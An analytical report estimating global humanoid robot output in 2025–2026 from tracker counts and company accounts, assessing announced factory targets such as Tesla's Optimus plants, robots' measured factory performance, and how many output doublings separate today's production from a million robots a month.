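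If Counterpoint's count is right, Unitree's average humanoid price has fallen by between a third and a half in a year. Humanoids brought in about half of Unitree's revenue in 2025. If that share has held, the average price in 2026 is about 83,000 yuan. If all of this year's extra revenue came from humanoids, the average is about 111,000 yuan, based on the 595 million yuan that Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026) reported for humanoids in the first nine months of 2025. Such a fall is quite believable, since Yicai lists the G1 from 85,000 yuan and the smaller R1 Air from 29,900 yuan. The accounts are compatible with Counterpoint's count but don't confirm it, and they would fit a somewhat lower count better.

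UBTech sold 1,079 full-size robots in 2025 for 820 million yuan, or about 760,000 yuan each. The number sold rose 35,866 percent in a year, which implies that the company sold only three in 2024. Omdia's estimate of 1,000 for 2025 was close to the company's figure, but Counterpoint's share of just over 5 percent, or a little over 800 robots, was low.

UBTech reported revenue of 1.27 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. About 1,000 humanoids at last year's price of 760,000 yuan would account for 760 million of this, leaving a plausible amount for its other products. But selling 3,200 robots at that price in the third quarter would have brought in 2.4 billion yuan, nearly twice the revenue of the previous six months. Either most of those robots came from the new reception line at a much lower price, or Counterpoint's count is wrong. It is unclear which, because UBTech's half-year accounts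 end in June.

AgiBot's figures come from company announcements. Its revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Dividing by shipments gives about 203,000 yuan per robot in 2025 and at most 206,000 in the first half of 2026. Robot prices could still have fallen between the two periods, because revenue also includes services and other products, and growth there could have offset the fall.

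Company revenues allow a similar test of the industry estimates for 2025. Unitree and UBTech together earned about $243 million from humanoids, and Counterpoint puts AgiBot's sales at more than $140 million, for a total of at least $383 million. If IDC's worldwide estimate of $440 million is right, the remaining makers sold about 7,000 robots for $57 million, or roughly $8,000 each. Counterpoint's estimate of more than $500 million and 16,000 robots implies about $20,000 per robot for the same makers. The lower price is possible if most of those machines were small models for schools and shows, but IDC probably either underestimated revenue or overcounted the smaller makers' robots.

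### The baseline for 2025 and the run rate for 2026

The best estimate of output in 2025 is about 18,000 humanoids, or 1,500 a month. IDC's count of shipments is about that size, and IDC came closest to Unitree's accounts. The revenue test suggests that shipments may have been a little lower, perhaps 16,000 or 17,000, but factories also built robots that they had not shipped by the end of the year, so output was higher than shipments. A plausible range for output is 14,000 to 21,000. Denain and Rivière used 16,000, which is within this range, and using their figure would change the distance to any target by only a sixth of a doubling.

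For 2026, the latest quarter is a better guide to the present pace than any annual total. Its 16,000 humanoids amount to about 64,000 a year, or 5,300 a month, which is 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. The annual rate would be nearer 54,000 if Counterpoint's third-quarter count is as high relative to Smart Analytics Global's as its first-half count seems to have been, and about 53,000 if UBTech's sales fell back to their earlier level. Even 64,000 is only about a tenth of the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide install in a year.

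## Announced factories and targets, and how far to trust them

Humanoid makers have announced plans far larger than anything they have built. Tesla, which made about 800 humanoids in 2025 by the highest tracker estimate, is working on two production lines with a combined design capacity of 11 million robots a year. At full capacity, those lines would supply 92 percent of the AI 2027 rate. If such plans were reliable, ordinary business would bring the world close to a million robots a month without superintelligence. Past targets have a mixed record, and anyone can check most of them against public information.

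### How to read a target

Four questions sort out most announcements:

1. What does the number count? Besides output and design capacity, it may be a number of orders or a total over several years.
2. How far along is the line? It may be planned, under construction, installed or running. Only a running line has an output to compare with the target.
3. Who gave the number, and when? Tesla files its quarterly updates with the US securities regulator, so a figure there deserves more weight than one that an executive gives on stage.
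4. What did the company achieve against its previous target?

Tesla's car business shows why the second question matters. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns in its capacity table that installed capacity is not the current production rate, and that limits may appear as output approaches capacity. The Model 3 and Model Y plants can build at least 2.1 million cars a year. They built 443,000 in the second quarter of 2026, about 83 percent of a quarter's capacity. The Cybertruck line can make more than 125,000 a year, but Tesla built only 8,822 vehicles across all its other models that quarter, so the line ran at no more than 28 percent of capacity. Weak demand probably explains much of the shortfall. Still, a forecast based on design capacity would have been about 20 percent too high for the established Model 3 and Model Y, and at least three and a half times actual output for the newer Cybertruck.

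### Tesla's record with Optimus

Tesla has been developing the humanoid robot Optimus since 2021. In early 2025, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, set a goal of building 5,000 that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Press reports later put the 2025 goal at 2,000. The Verge article *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon* called it unlikely that Tesla had reached the original 5,000. The highest tracker estimate, about 800 robots, is 16 percent of the original goal and 40 percent of the reduced one.

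Tesla's date for selling robots to other companies has also slipped by at least a year. In July 2024 Musk hoped for high production for outside customers in 2026. By October 2026 he expected the first such deliveries towards the end of 2027, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026), a French dossier that tracks the company's statements about the robot. He gave roughly the same date at the annual shareholder meeting in December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026).

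Tesla has done better with construction. In October 2025 Musk promised a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, and an unveiling of the third version of Optimus in February or March, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The line began production in October 2026, before the deadline but at a tiny fraction of its capacity. Tesla still hadn't shown the latest version in public by then, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026), so the unveiling was more than half a year late.

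Tesla's dates for installing equipment therefore deserve more trust than its dates for useful robots, and its unit numbers deserve the least.

### The Fremont conversion

In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X at its plant in Fremont, California, and use the space for a factory with a capacity of a million Optimus robots a year. Executives cautioned that output would rise slowly at first and wouldn't matter to the company's results for some time, according to MarketBeat (2026).

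In its April shareholder update, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), Tesla described a first-generation line "designed for 1 million robots a year" and listed it as under construction, although preparations were only about to begin. By July it had removed the car lines and was installing the robot lines. It expected to use the first robots to collect training data and develop further functions. According to Infobae (2026), Tesla's October update changed Fremont's status to "initial ramp" and reported the company's first production-quality robots. Tesla added that it would keep adjusting the hardware and the process, but that the process was already suitable for a commercial product.

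The conversion took about five and a half months, which is quick by normal standards. The last cars left the line in early May, workers dismantled the old equipment in 46 days, and robot production had started by 21 October. Most of the new equipment was in place by then, but Tesla still had to debug around 10,000 components and production details, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

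But starting a production line is much easier than running it at full capacity. Musk told investors in October that reaching 20,000 robots a week would probably take "at least a year and perhaps a little longer", as cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reported in German. On that estimate, getting from the last car to the full robot rate would take at least 17 months, and less than a third of that time would be spent clearing the space and starting production.

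Several outlets reported Musk's estimate as a deadline. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), for example, gives a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That date is consistent with Musk's estimate, but he gave a year as the minimum. He said at the December meeting that he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). "At scale" could mean far fewer than 20,000 a week.

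A rate of 20,000 a week is 1.04 million a year, or about 87,000 a month. If Tesla reached it, Fremont alone would make 16 times as many humanoids as the whole world did in the third quarter of 2026, but still only about a twelfth as many robots as the AI 2027 rate requires.

### How many Optimus robots Tesla makes now

Tesla hasn't published an output figure. The October update gave neither a number of robots nor a price, and on 8 November Tesla Mag still listed the number built at Fremont as unknown. The December reports by MarketBeat and 凤凰网 mention targets and dates but no production count.

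The only available figure comes from the technology news site The Information. According to a summary of its report in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for an automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla made the August robots before the start of production it announced in October, so they probably came from trial runs or a smaller line.

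If "several hundred" a week means 300 to 500, Tesla is building robots at a rate of 16,000 to 26,000 a year. That would put it among the largest humanoid makers, level with Unitree or AgiBot. But Counterpoint's figures imply that Tesla shipped fewer than 800 humanoids in the third quarter, and at 300 a week it would have built more than that in August alone. The likely explanation is that Tesla keeps nearly all of its robots. Lambert reports that most are used for internal testing, training and data collection, and that the ones working in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

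If the report is right, the trackers' totals understate world output. Nine weeks at 300 to 500 robots a week would add 2,700 to 4,500 to the 16,000 that Counterpoint counted for the third quarter. That would raise the run rate noticeably, but the figure comes from one press report, so the estimate of 64,000 humanoids a year should stand until Tesla publishes a count.

The same figures allow a rough check on the old goal of 50,000 robots in 2026. If output rose steadily from 400 a week at the start of August to 1,000 a week at the end of December, Tesla would build about 15,000 robots in those five months. With perhaps another thousand from earlier in the year, it would reach around a third of the goal. That would be more robots than in 2025 and a larger share of the year's goal.

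### Can Fremont reach 20,000 a week?

Going from 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026 to 20,000 a week a year later takes 4.3 doublings, or one every twelve weeks. Tesla's reported tenfold rise between the second quarter and August was faster, but it started from a few dozen robots a week, when extra technicians and a few more test benches could make a large difference.

Musk gives the best reasons for doubt. In the July earnings call, transcribed by AllMind, he called Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made, because every part is new. Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windshields for its cars from existing suppliers, but for the robot it has had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla also builds almost all the production equipment. This gives the company control over the schedule, but it means Tesla has to solve problems that a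 car maker would normally leave to experienced suppliers.

According to Lambert, the robots now coming off the line are also not the version that Tesla plans to sell, which has to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability. The hands break easily, parts arrive at the assembly line misaligned, and suppliers struggle to keep quality up at high volume. Musk confirmed in October that parts of the design were still changing, and he hoped to settle the remaining problems by the end of 2027. Each significant change to a hand or joint may require new tools and another round of debugging on a line that is supposed to be speeding up. The supply of rare-earth magnets is a further constraint.

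There are also good reasons for optimism. Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion across the company in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and it gave up two car models to make room for the robot. It doesn't need outside customers during the first year, because it can use the robots to collect its own data. Few other companies could sustain losses on a product like this for so long.

Tesla will probably make tens of thousands of Optimus robots in 2027, but it looks unlikely to reach its target of 20,000 a week by the end of that year. In 2025 it made at most a sixth of the robots it had planned, and a similar shortfall would mean about 3,000 a week. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single year, but it is a better starting point than the target.

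### The Texas plant

Tesla's second Optimus plant is in Austin, Texas, next to its existing factory. In its April update, Tesla wrote that it was designing the line for a "long-term annual production capacity of 10 million robots". Construction was well under way by July, and in October Tesla still listed the plant as under construction. The line is meant for the fourth version of Optimus, for which Tesla plans to make even more of the parts itself, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

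Ten million robots a year would be five-sixths of the AI 2027 rate and more than five times the number of cars Tesla makes annually in all its plants. Tesla has given no year for reaching it, and the plant is for a robot that doesn't yet exist as a product. The construction site is evidence that Tesla intends to make many more robots than Fremont can, but it is almost no help in judging whether the eventual number will be 10 million a year or one million. A forecast of the next two or three years should give the Texas figure very little weight.

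### Other makers

The American start-ups also have far more announced capacity than output. Figure AI presented its BotQ plant in March 2025 with a first line for up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and later set a goal of 100,000 robots over four years, an average of 25,000 a year. When Agility Robotics announced its RoboFab factory in Salem, Oregon, in September 2023, it expected to make hundreds of its Digit robots in the first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year.

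Together the two plants would have a capacity of at least 22,000 robots a year. But Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that all makers outside China shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Even if BotQ and RoboFab had made all of those, they would have been shipping at about 5 percent of capacity. Any robots that the companies built and kept, as Tesla has done, would raise this figure. RoboFab has had three years to fill its line, so it seems to be held back more by a lack of orders, or of a robot that customers want in large numbers, than by construction time.

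Hyundai, the South Korean car maker that owns Boston Dynamics, has a more modest plan and a clearer source of demand. At the CES trade show in January 2026, it announced a factory that would make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, when it plans to start using Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid at its car plant in Georgia. Because Hyundai can buy its own robots, it doesn't need outside customers to keep the factory busy, but it can also postpone the plan without breaking a contract.

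1X, a company of Norwegian origin that makes a home humanoid called NEO, agreed in December 2025 to supply up to 10,000 robots between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT. Those companies could buy far fewer. The Chinese car maker Xpeng said in November 2025 that it aimed to mass-produce its Iron humanoid by the end of 2026. It gave no quantity, so it might claim success after making a few hundred robots.

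The leading Chinese makers have a better record. AgiBot set a goal of up to 5,000 robots for 2025, the same number as Musk, and the trackers credit it with between 5,100 and 5,200. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in early 2026 that he expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids that year. By Counterpoint's count, Unitree had shipped about 11,200 by the end of September and would finish the year at around 15,400 if it kept up its third-quarter pace. The company is using part of the money from its stock market listing to build a new factory, which is a better guide to its plans for 2027 and later than to its present output.

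UBTech is harder to judge. It raised its 2026 guidance for the Walker S, its factory humanoid, to 5,000, nearly five times the number of full-size robots it sold in 2025. Counterpoint's figures give UBTech about 4,200 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, but most of them came in a third quarter that ITHome linked to a new line of reception robots. Reception robots shouldn't count towards the Walker S target.

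| Company and plant | Target | Due | Stage | Last known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 20,000 a week; line designed for 1 million a year | late 2027 at the earliest | running, early ramp | several hundred a week in August 2026 (press report) |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million a year | no date | under construction | none |
| Figure AI, BotQ | 12,000 a year at first; 100,000 in total over four years | about 2029 for the total | running | tens to 500 in 2025 |
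| Agility, RoboFab | more than 10,000 a year | no date | running | tens to 500 in 2025 |
| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics | 30,000 a year | 2028 | planned | under 800 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 1X | up to 10,000 ordered by one customer group | 2030 | order agreed | under 800 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Xpeng | mass production, no quantity | end of 2026 | in preparation when announced | under 800 in the third quarter of 2026 |
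| Unitree | 10,000–20,000 shipped | 2026 | running; new plant planned | about 11,200 in nine months of 2026 |
| AgiBot | up to 5,000 | 2025 | running | 5,100–5,200 in 2025; about 14,300 in nine months of 2026 |
| UBTech | 5,000 Walker S | 2026 | running | about 4,200 humanoids of all kinds in nine months of 2026 |

The "under 800" entries are upper limits, inferred from these makers' absence from Counterpoint's top five. The true numbers may be close to zero.

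Judging from the table, a company's target for the next twelve months is a reasonable forecast if the company already ships thousands of robots. AgiBot reached its goal and Unitree is on course for its own. The design capacity of a new line is an upper limit, and output in the first years may be a few percent of it. This also fits the companies' incentives, because customers could soon check the goals that Unitree and AgiBot set, whereas a capacity figure is easy to announce and helps to raise money.

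### What Chinese policy adds

In November 2023 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidelines that called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and a secure, reliable supply chain by 2027. The ministry didn't define mass production, but Chinese makers' 14,400 humanoids in 2025 would meet most definitions.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues this support. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, named embodied AI as one of several future industries that should become new sources of growth, alongside others such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. Embodied AI is the Chinese policy term for AI that acts through a physical body, including humanoids. The proposals set no production target for robots. Their effect depends on how local governments, state funds and banks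 respond. In past plans, a mention at this level has usually brought cheap land, loans and pilot projects.

The same government has warned that the industry may be growing too fast. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She wanted to prevent large numbers of very similar robots from flooding the market and squeezing out research. China has had this problem before with solar panels and electric cars, where local support helped create more factories than the market needed.

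In a wartime-style ramp-up, a government could fill idle production lines much faster than it could build new ones, but there probably aren't many idle lines yet. Most Chinese makers outside the top few are small engineering teams with a prototype and a workshop, so taking over a hundred of them would give a planner plenty of engineers but few production lines.

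## How much work today's robots can do

A robot that loads welding machines and one that dances at a shopping centre each count as one humanoid. Only the first would help to build up industry, so unit counts need adjusting for ability.

### Who buys humanoids, and why

Most humanoids go to customers who don't expect them to produce goods. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, performance, research and data production (using robots to record examples for training AI) together made up more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance, which includes unstaffed pharmacies, made up about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics 5 percent.

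In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues, according to ITHome. AgiBot, for example, expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still testing robots, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Smart Analytics Global's figures seem to conflict with Counterpoint's, but both can be right because "commercial" is a broad word. Linda Sui, the firm's founder, said in a statement carried by WAM that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of first-half shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. Commercial customers include theme parks that buy robot guides and firms that rent out robots for shows. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics categories add up to 37 percent, so to get above 70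 percent, Smart Analytics Global must count as commercial many robots that Counterpoint classes as entertainment or research, most likely rental robots. The share used in factories and warehouses could therefore still be below 20 percent.

IDC, which uses a third definition of real-world work, estimates that about 30 percent of first-half shipments went into such work, up from 16 percent in 2025, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The rest went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. IDC's 30 percent probably includes shop and service jobs, which would put it close to Counterpoint's 37 percent.

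Not all orders for factory robots come from factories. UBTech's second-largest order for its Walker robots in 2025, worth 159 million yuan, came from a data collection centre in Zigong (RoboticsTomorrow, *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*, 2025). Marco Wang of Interact Analysis said government-sponsored research centres accounted for most Chinese deployments (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026).

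Manufacturers rarely buy humanoids mainly for their present productivity. Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, said that carmakers order them for fear of falling behind competitors such as Tesla. Clothing factories turn to them because they can't recruit enough people. Many car plants are old halls with aisles and workstations sized for people, and rebuilding them for ordinary automation can cost more than the machines, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Critics doubt that the human shape is worth its price. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

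In January 2026 Counterpoint Research forecast that logistics, manufacturing and automotive customers would take 72 percent of installations in 2027. A fourfold rise from their 18 percent share in early 2026 looks unlikely while most factory projects are trials.

### Epoch AI's ratings

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is the most careful public review of robot abilities. It assesses the best robot of any shape on each of 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks, based on success rate, speed relative to a person, cost, and ability to cope with new objects and places (transfer). It places each task in one of five categories: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment, and production deployment.

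| Industrial task | Rating | Best evidence, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, works at close to human speed; over 99% reliability in such warehouses |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid managed a claimed 95% for an hour, about four times slower than a worker |
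| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots turned keys and laced shoes, typically 3–5 times slower than people |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No robot has attempted the whole task |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot held planks in place while a person did the screwing |

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Because a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for some of the difference, Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle than transfer, the ability to use a learned skill in a new setting. Most demonstrations showed a robot that engineers had trained on one task in one setting, and few showed what happened when the setting changed.

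Their evidence included research papers and interviews with roboticists, but much of it was video and figures from the robot makers, so they didn't assume any ability that a company hadn't shown. They gave more weight to an hour of uncut footage than to an edited clip, and noted where a sped-up video made the robot's pace hard to judge. This rule could underrate a company that keeps its best results private, but companies that are raising money have little reason to do that.

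The weak ratings are for the skills that a rapid industrial build-up would need. Fitting out a new factory involves a lot of cabling and assembly from unfamiliar parts. Construction is harder still because a building site changes every day. The robots now on sites mostly do single steps such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying.

### Results from working factories

The best-documented factory deployment is at Longcheer Technology's plant in Nanchang, which makes tablets for other brands. AgiBot's G2, which The Robot Report classes as a semi-humanoid, picks tablets off a conveyor there, places them in test machines and sorts out the defective ones. In one run, reported in April, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026).

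In June AgiBot livestreamed the robots for six days. The company reported 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, a 99.99 percent success rate and 17,625 tablets (AGIBOT (2026)). That success rate means about six failed tasks. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that eight robots took part and describes the test as running around the clock. Zhang (2026), in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, reports that the robots worked the factory's hours, from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits the 64 hours better.

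If all eight robots worked throughout, each finished a task about every 28 seconds. A single operation takes a G2 only 18 to 20 seconds, so the robots probably spent about a third of their time waiting.

Early in the livestream, one robot lost contact with its test machine, two tablets piled up, and staff had to step in. Engineers had already fixed about 60 problems since the robots arrived on a secondary line in December 2025, including faulty sensor readings that caused collisions.

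The best evidence on transfer in a factory also comes from Longcheer. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and copies of it took one to two weeks each. Switching the line to another product, including retraining, took at most four hours, according to Our Today, and the robots coped when a tablet was up to a centimetre out of place. But these are variations on one job. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that algorithm engineers still have to train the robots for every new application, and that the remaining problem is matching human pace with very high reliability.

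On an assembly line for car safety equipment, a G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That was its best time, on identical metal parts. Soft materials are harder to handle. Aitu, which makes sewing robots, claims a 97 percent success rate at separating pieces of fabric, but only for one product and one type of cloth. With three failures in every hundred attempts, a worker would have to stay nearby.

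UBTech has tried its Walker robots at many carmakers, including BYD, Geely and FAW-Volkswagen, and at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. These trials have produced few public measurements. UBTech reports that a Walker trained for three weeks handling totes at Zeekr, one of Geely's brands, but gives no success rate. The most useful figure came from Tam, who put the Walker S2 at 30 to 50 percent of human productivity, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. As a marketing executive, he had reason to round up. UBTech aims for 80 percent of human productivity by 2027. A person also has to change the robot's hand between tasks.

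Figure's 11-month trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The robots placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for ordinary robot arms to weld. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded. The company's targets were an 84-second cycle, correct placement in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no human interventions in a shift, but it didn't publish how often the robots met them.

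Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. The running time averages about 150 seconds per cycle, well above the 84-second target. Some of that may be time spent waiting for the next car, in which case the robots could have met the target while moving. The forearm failed more often than any other robot component, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. In August 2026 a BMW logistics executive said the Figure robots on test at the plant were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops).

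Agility's Digit has had the longest commercial run, nearly three years. It has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia and about 25,000 at the sites of the parts maker Schaeffler, the latter with roughly 98 percent accuracy (Sellers), or about 500 errors. Companies pay about $500,000 to try Digit in their own operations.

Nearly all of these figures come from the robot makers, which choose what to publish. They have probably left out failed trials, so the average humanoid in a factory does worse than the figures indicate.

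### How many workers they replace

A worker-equivalent puts all this into one number:

workers replaced = robots in production work × (hours a day ÷ 8) × speed relative to a person

Counterpoint's manufacturing and logistics shares for the first half of 2026 add up to 18 percent. If that share also holds for the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, about 6,840 of them are in manufacturing and logistics. Working 20 hours a day at a tenth to a third of human speed, they would do the work of 1,700 to 5,700 people on eight-hour shifts.

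The 18 percent is probably too high for the full nine months, because the third quarter's growth came mostly from robots that serve the public. If factories and warehouses had received none of that quarter's robots, their share would be about 10 percent. In June, AgiBot expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots to industry, warehouses and commercial services by the end of the year, according to Zhang. That is about 5 percent of what it would ship in 2026 at its third-quarter pace.

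| Assumptions | Robots at work | Hours a day | Speed relative to a person | Workers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in production work | 3,800 | 20 | 1/10 to 1/3 | 950–3,200 |
| 18% in production work | 6,840 | 20 | 1/10 to 1/3 | 1,700–5,700 |
| 18%, with Longcheer's shift | 6,840 | 11 | 1/10 to 1/3 | 940–3,100 |
| 18%, as fast as a person | 6,840 | 20 | 1 | 17,100 |

The 20-hour day is generous, since the robots at Longcheer worked 11 hours and those at BMW worked 10. Most humanoids can work for only a few hours on a battery, according to *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026), although the Walker S2 can swap its own battery. The calculation also leaves out the engineers who look after the robots. But robots can work at weekends, which would add as much as 40 percent to the total.

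These corrections make little difference. American manufacturing alone employs 13 million people, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, and the highest figure in the table is about 0.1 percent of that.

By the same formula, if factories made a million robots a month with today's ability and every one did production work for 20 hours a day, each month's output would add the labour of 250,000 to 830,000 people. This labour would be limited to the narrow jobs that these robots can do.

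### What industrial arms do better

An industrial arm on a car line welds the same joint thousands of times, quickly and precisely, because engineers have programmed its movements and arranged everything around it. If the joint moves, the arm does nothing useful. Giving it a new task usually requires reprogramming and new tooling, and often a change to the line.

A worker-equivalent figure for robot arms would mislead because one arm may outpace several human welders at its own station but replace nobody at any other. AGIBOT concedes that traditional automation remains highly effective for fixed, fast and standardised processes, and it sells its robots for jobs that change more often. The French carmaker Renault operates 11,000 conventional robots and planned to have ten humanoids in service by the end of 2026, rising to 350 a year later (Centrum.cz).

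A third kind of robot, between these two, may matter more than either. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that uses AI to handle unfamiliar items, and it is among the few autonomous machines that Rivière and Denain rate as ready for production. Arms like this would be much easier to switch between products than the ones now on car lines.

### Is the baseline really near zero?

Humanoid output in 2026 is close to zero when measured in worker-equivalents, and there is a good case for keeping the estimate that low. The start-up Physical Intelligence tested its robot on a set of everyday challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The robot took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all of them and succeeded 52 percent of the time, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in factories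 or supply chains by 2028 (Sellers).

Hardware also limits what robots can do. Most of the humanoids sold are small models for shows and laboratories, and better software would not make them strong enough to lift a car door. Figure retired its Figure 02 fleet after the BMW trial and used what it had learned to build a new robot. If makers replace their robots every year or two, few old ones will be left to upgrade.

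The opposite argument is that robot hardware is already better than the software that controls it. The best evidence is Holson's challenges, which he designed to need abilities such as a sense of touch. He thought cameras and simple grippers couldn't replace those abilities, but he later told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what such hardware could do. Physical Intelligence got its results by having people steer the robot through each task many times and then training a model on the recordings. If a person can do a job by remote control, the robot's body is good enough for that job and it lacks the software.

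Better training can also close part of the gap quickly. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 homes they had never seen (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. Figure ran the test itself, and a robot that fails nearly half the time is no use in a factory. Still, the added data brought a sixfold gain on the weakness that Rivière and Denain considered most important.

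General AI models may also help. The AI company Anthropic tested them as supervisors of robot policies, the trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Newer models were better at spotting an action that was about to fail. Supervised policies did slightly worse overall than policies working alone, but the strongest models helped on tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

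On balance, the software argument is stronger for a scenario like AI 2027, which assumes AI far better than today's. Stanford's review describes training data as the bottleneck for robots. The largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded episodes, while language models train on trillions of words and word fragments. A superintelligence might get past that bottleneck, and some of the robots that now dance in theme parks could then do useful work.

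The upgrade would have a limited effect, however, because there are so few robots to upgrade. Makers have shipped roughly 56,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. If every one could suddenly match a person and work 20 hours a day, they would replace about 140,000 workers worldwide. New robots would replace about 13,000 more workers a month at the third-quarter production rate. Upgrading the 5 million industrial arms already in service would have a larger effect, if AI could make them flexible, though most would need cameras and new grippers first.

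It makes sense to use two baselines for the humanoid ramp, one for production and one for labour. Production, at about 5,300 units a month, shows what the factories and their suppliers can build, and better software would make each robot more valuable without any change to the production line. Humanoids today do the work of a few thousand people at most, which is too little to speed up the building of the next factory.

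## How many doublings separate today's output from a million a month

Makers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026. A million a month is 188 times that rate, or about 7.6 doublings.

Robot production in *AI 2027* keeps growing past a million a month, so the table adds later targets of five million a month (60 million a year) and a billion a year.

| Present output, robots a year | Doublings to 12 million a year | To 60 million a year | To 1 billion a year |
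|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in 2025: 16,000 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| Humanoids at the run rate of late 2026: 64,000 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Industrial robots in 2025: 600,000 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 10.7 |

The first row uses Denain and Rivière's count of 16,000 to match their doubling time. Uncertainty about the baselines makes little difference to the number of doublings. If the trackers missed the robots that Tesla builds and keeps, the true run rate may be closer to 80,000 than 64,000. That difference is a third of a doubling, or less than three months at the present pace.

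Measured in doublings from today's output, a million humanoids a month is more than halfway to a billion a year. If a million a month is easy to believe, a billion a year is worth taking seriously, unless something such as raw materials or demand stops the growth in between.

### How fast output is doubling now

The date output reaches any of these targets depends on the doubling time, which is far less certain than the number of doublings because estimates of it vary with the tracker and the months used.

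| Period compared | Tracker | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | IDC | 6.1-fold | 4.6 months |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Counterpoint | nearly 4-fold | about 6 months |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 3.7-fold | 6.3 months |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Counterpoint | 2.1-fold | 5.6 months |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 1.3-fold | 17 months |
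| First half of 2026 to third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint | 1.45-fold | 8.3 months |

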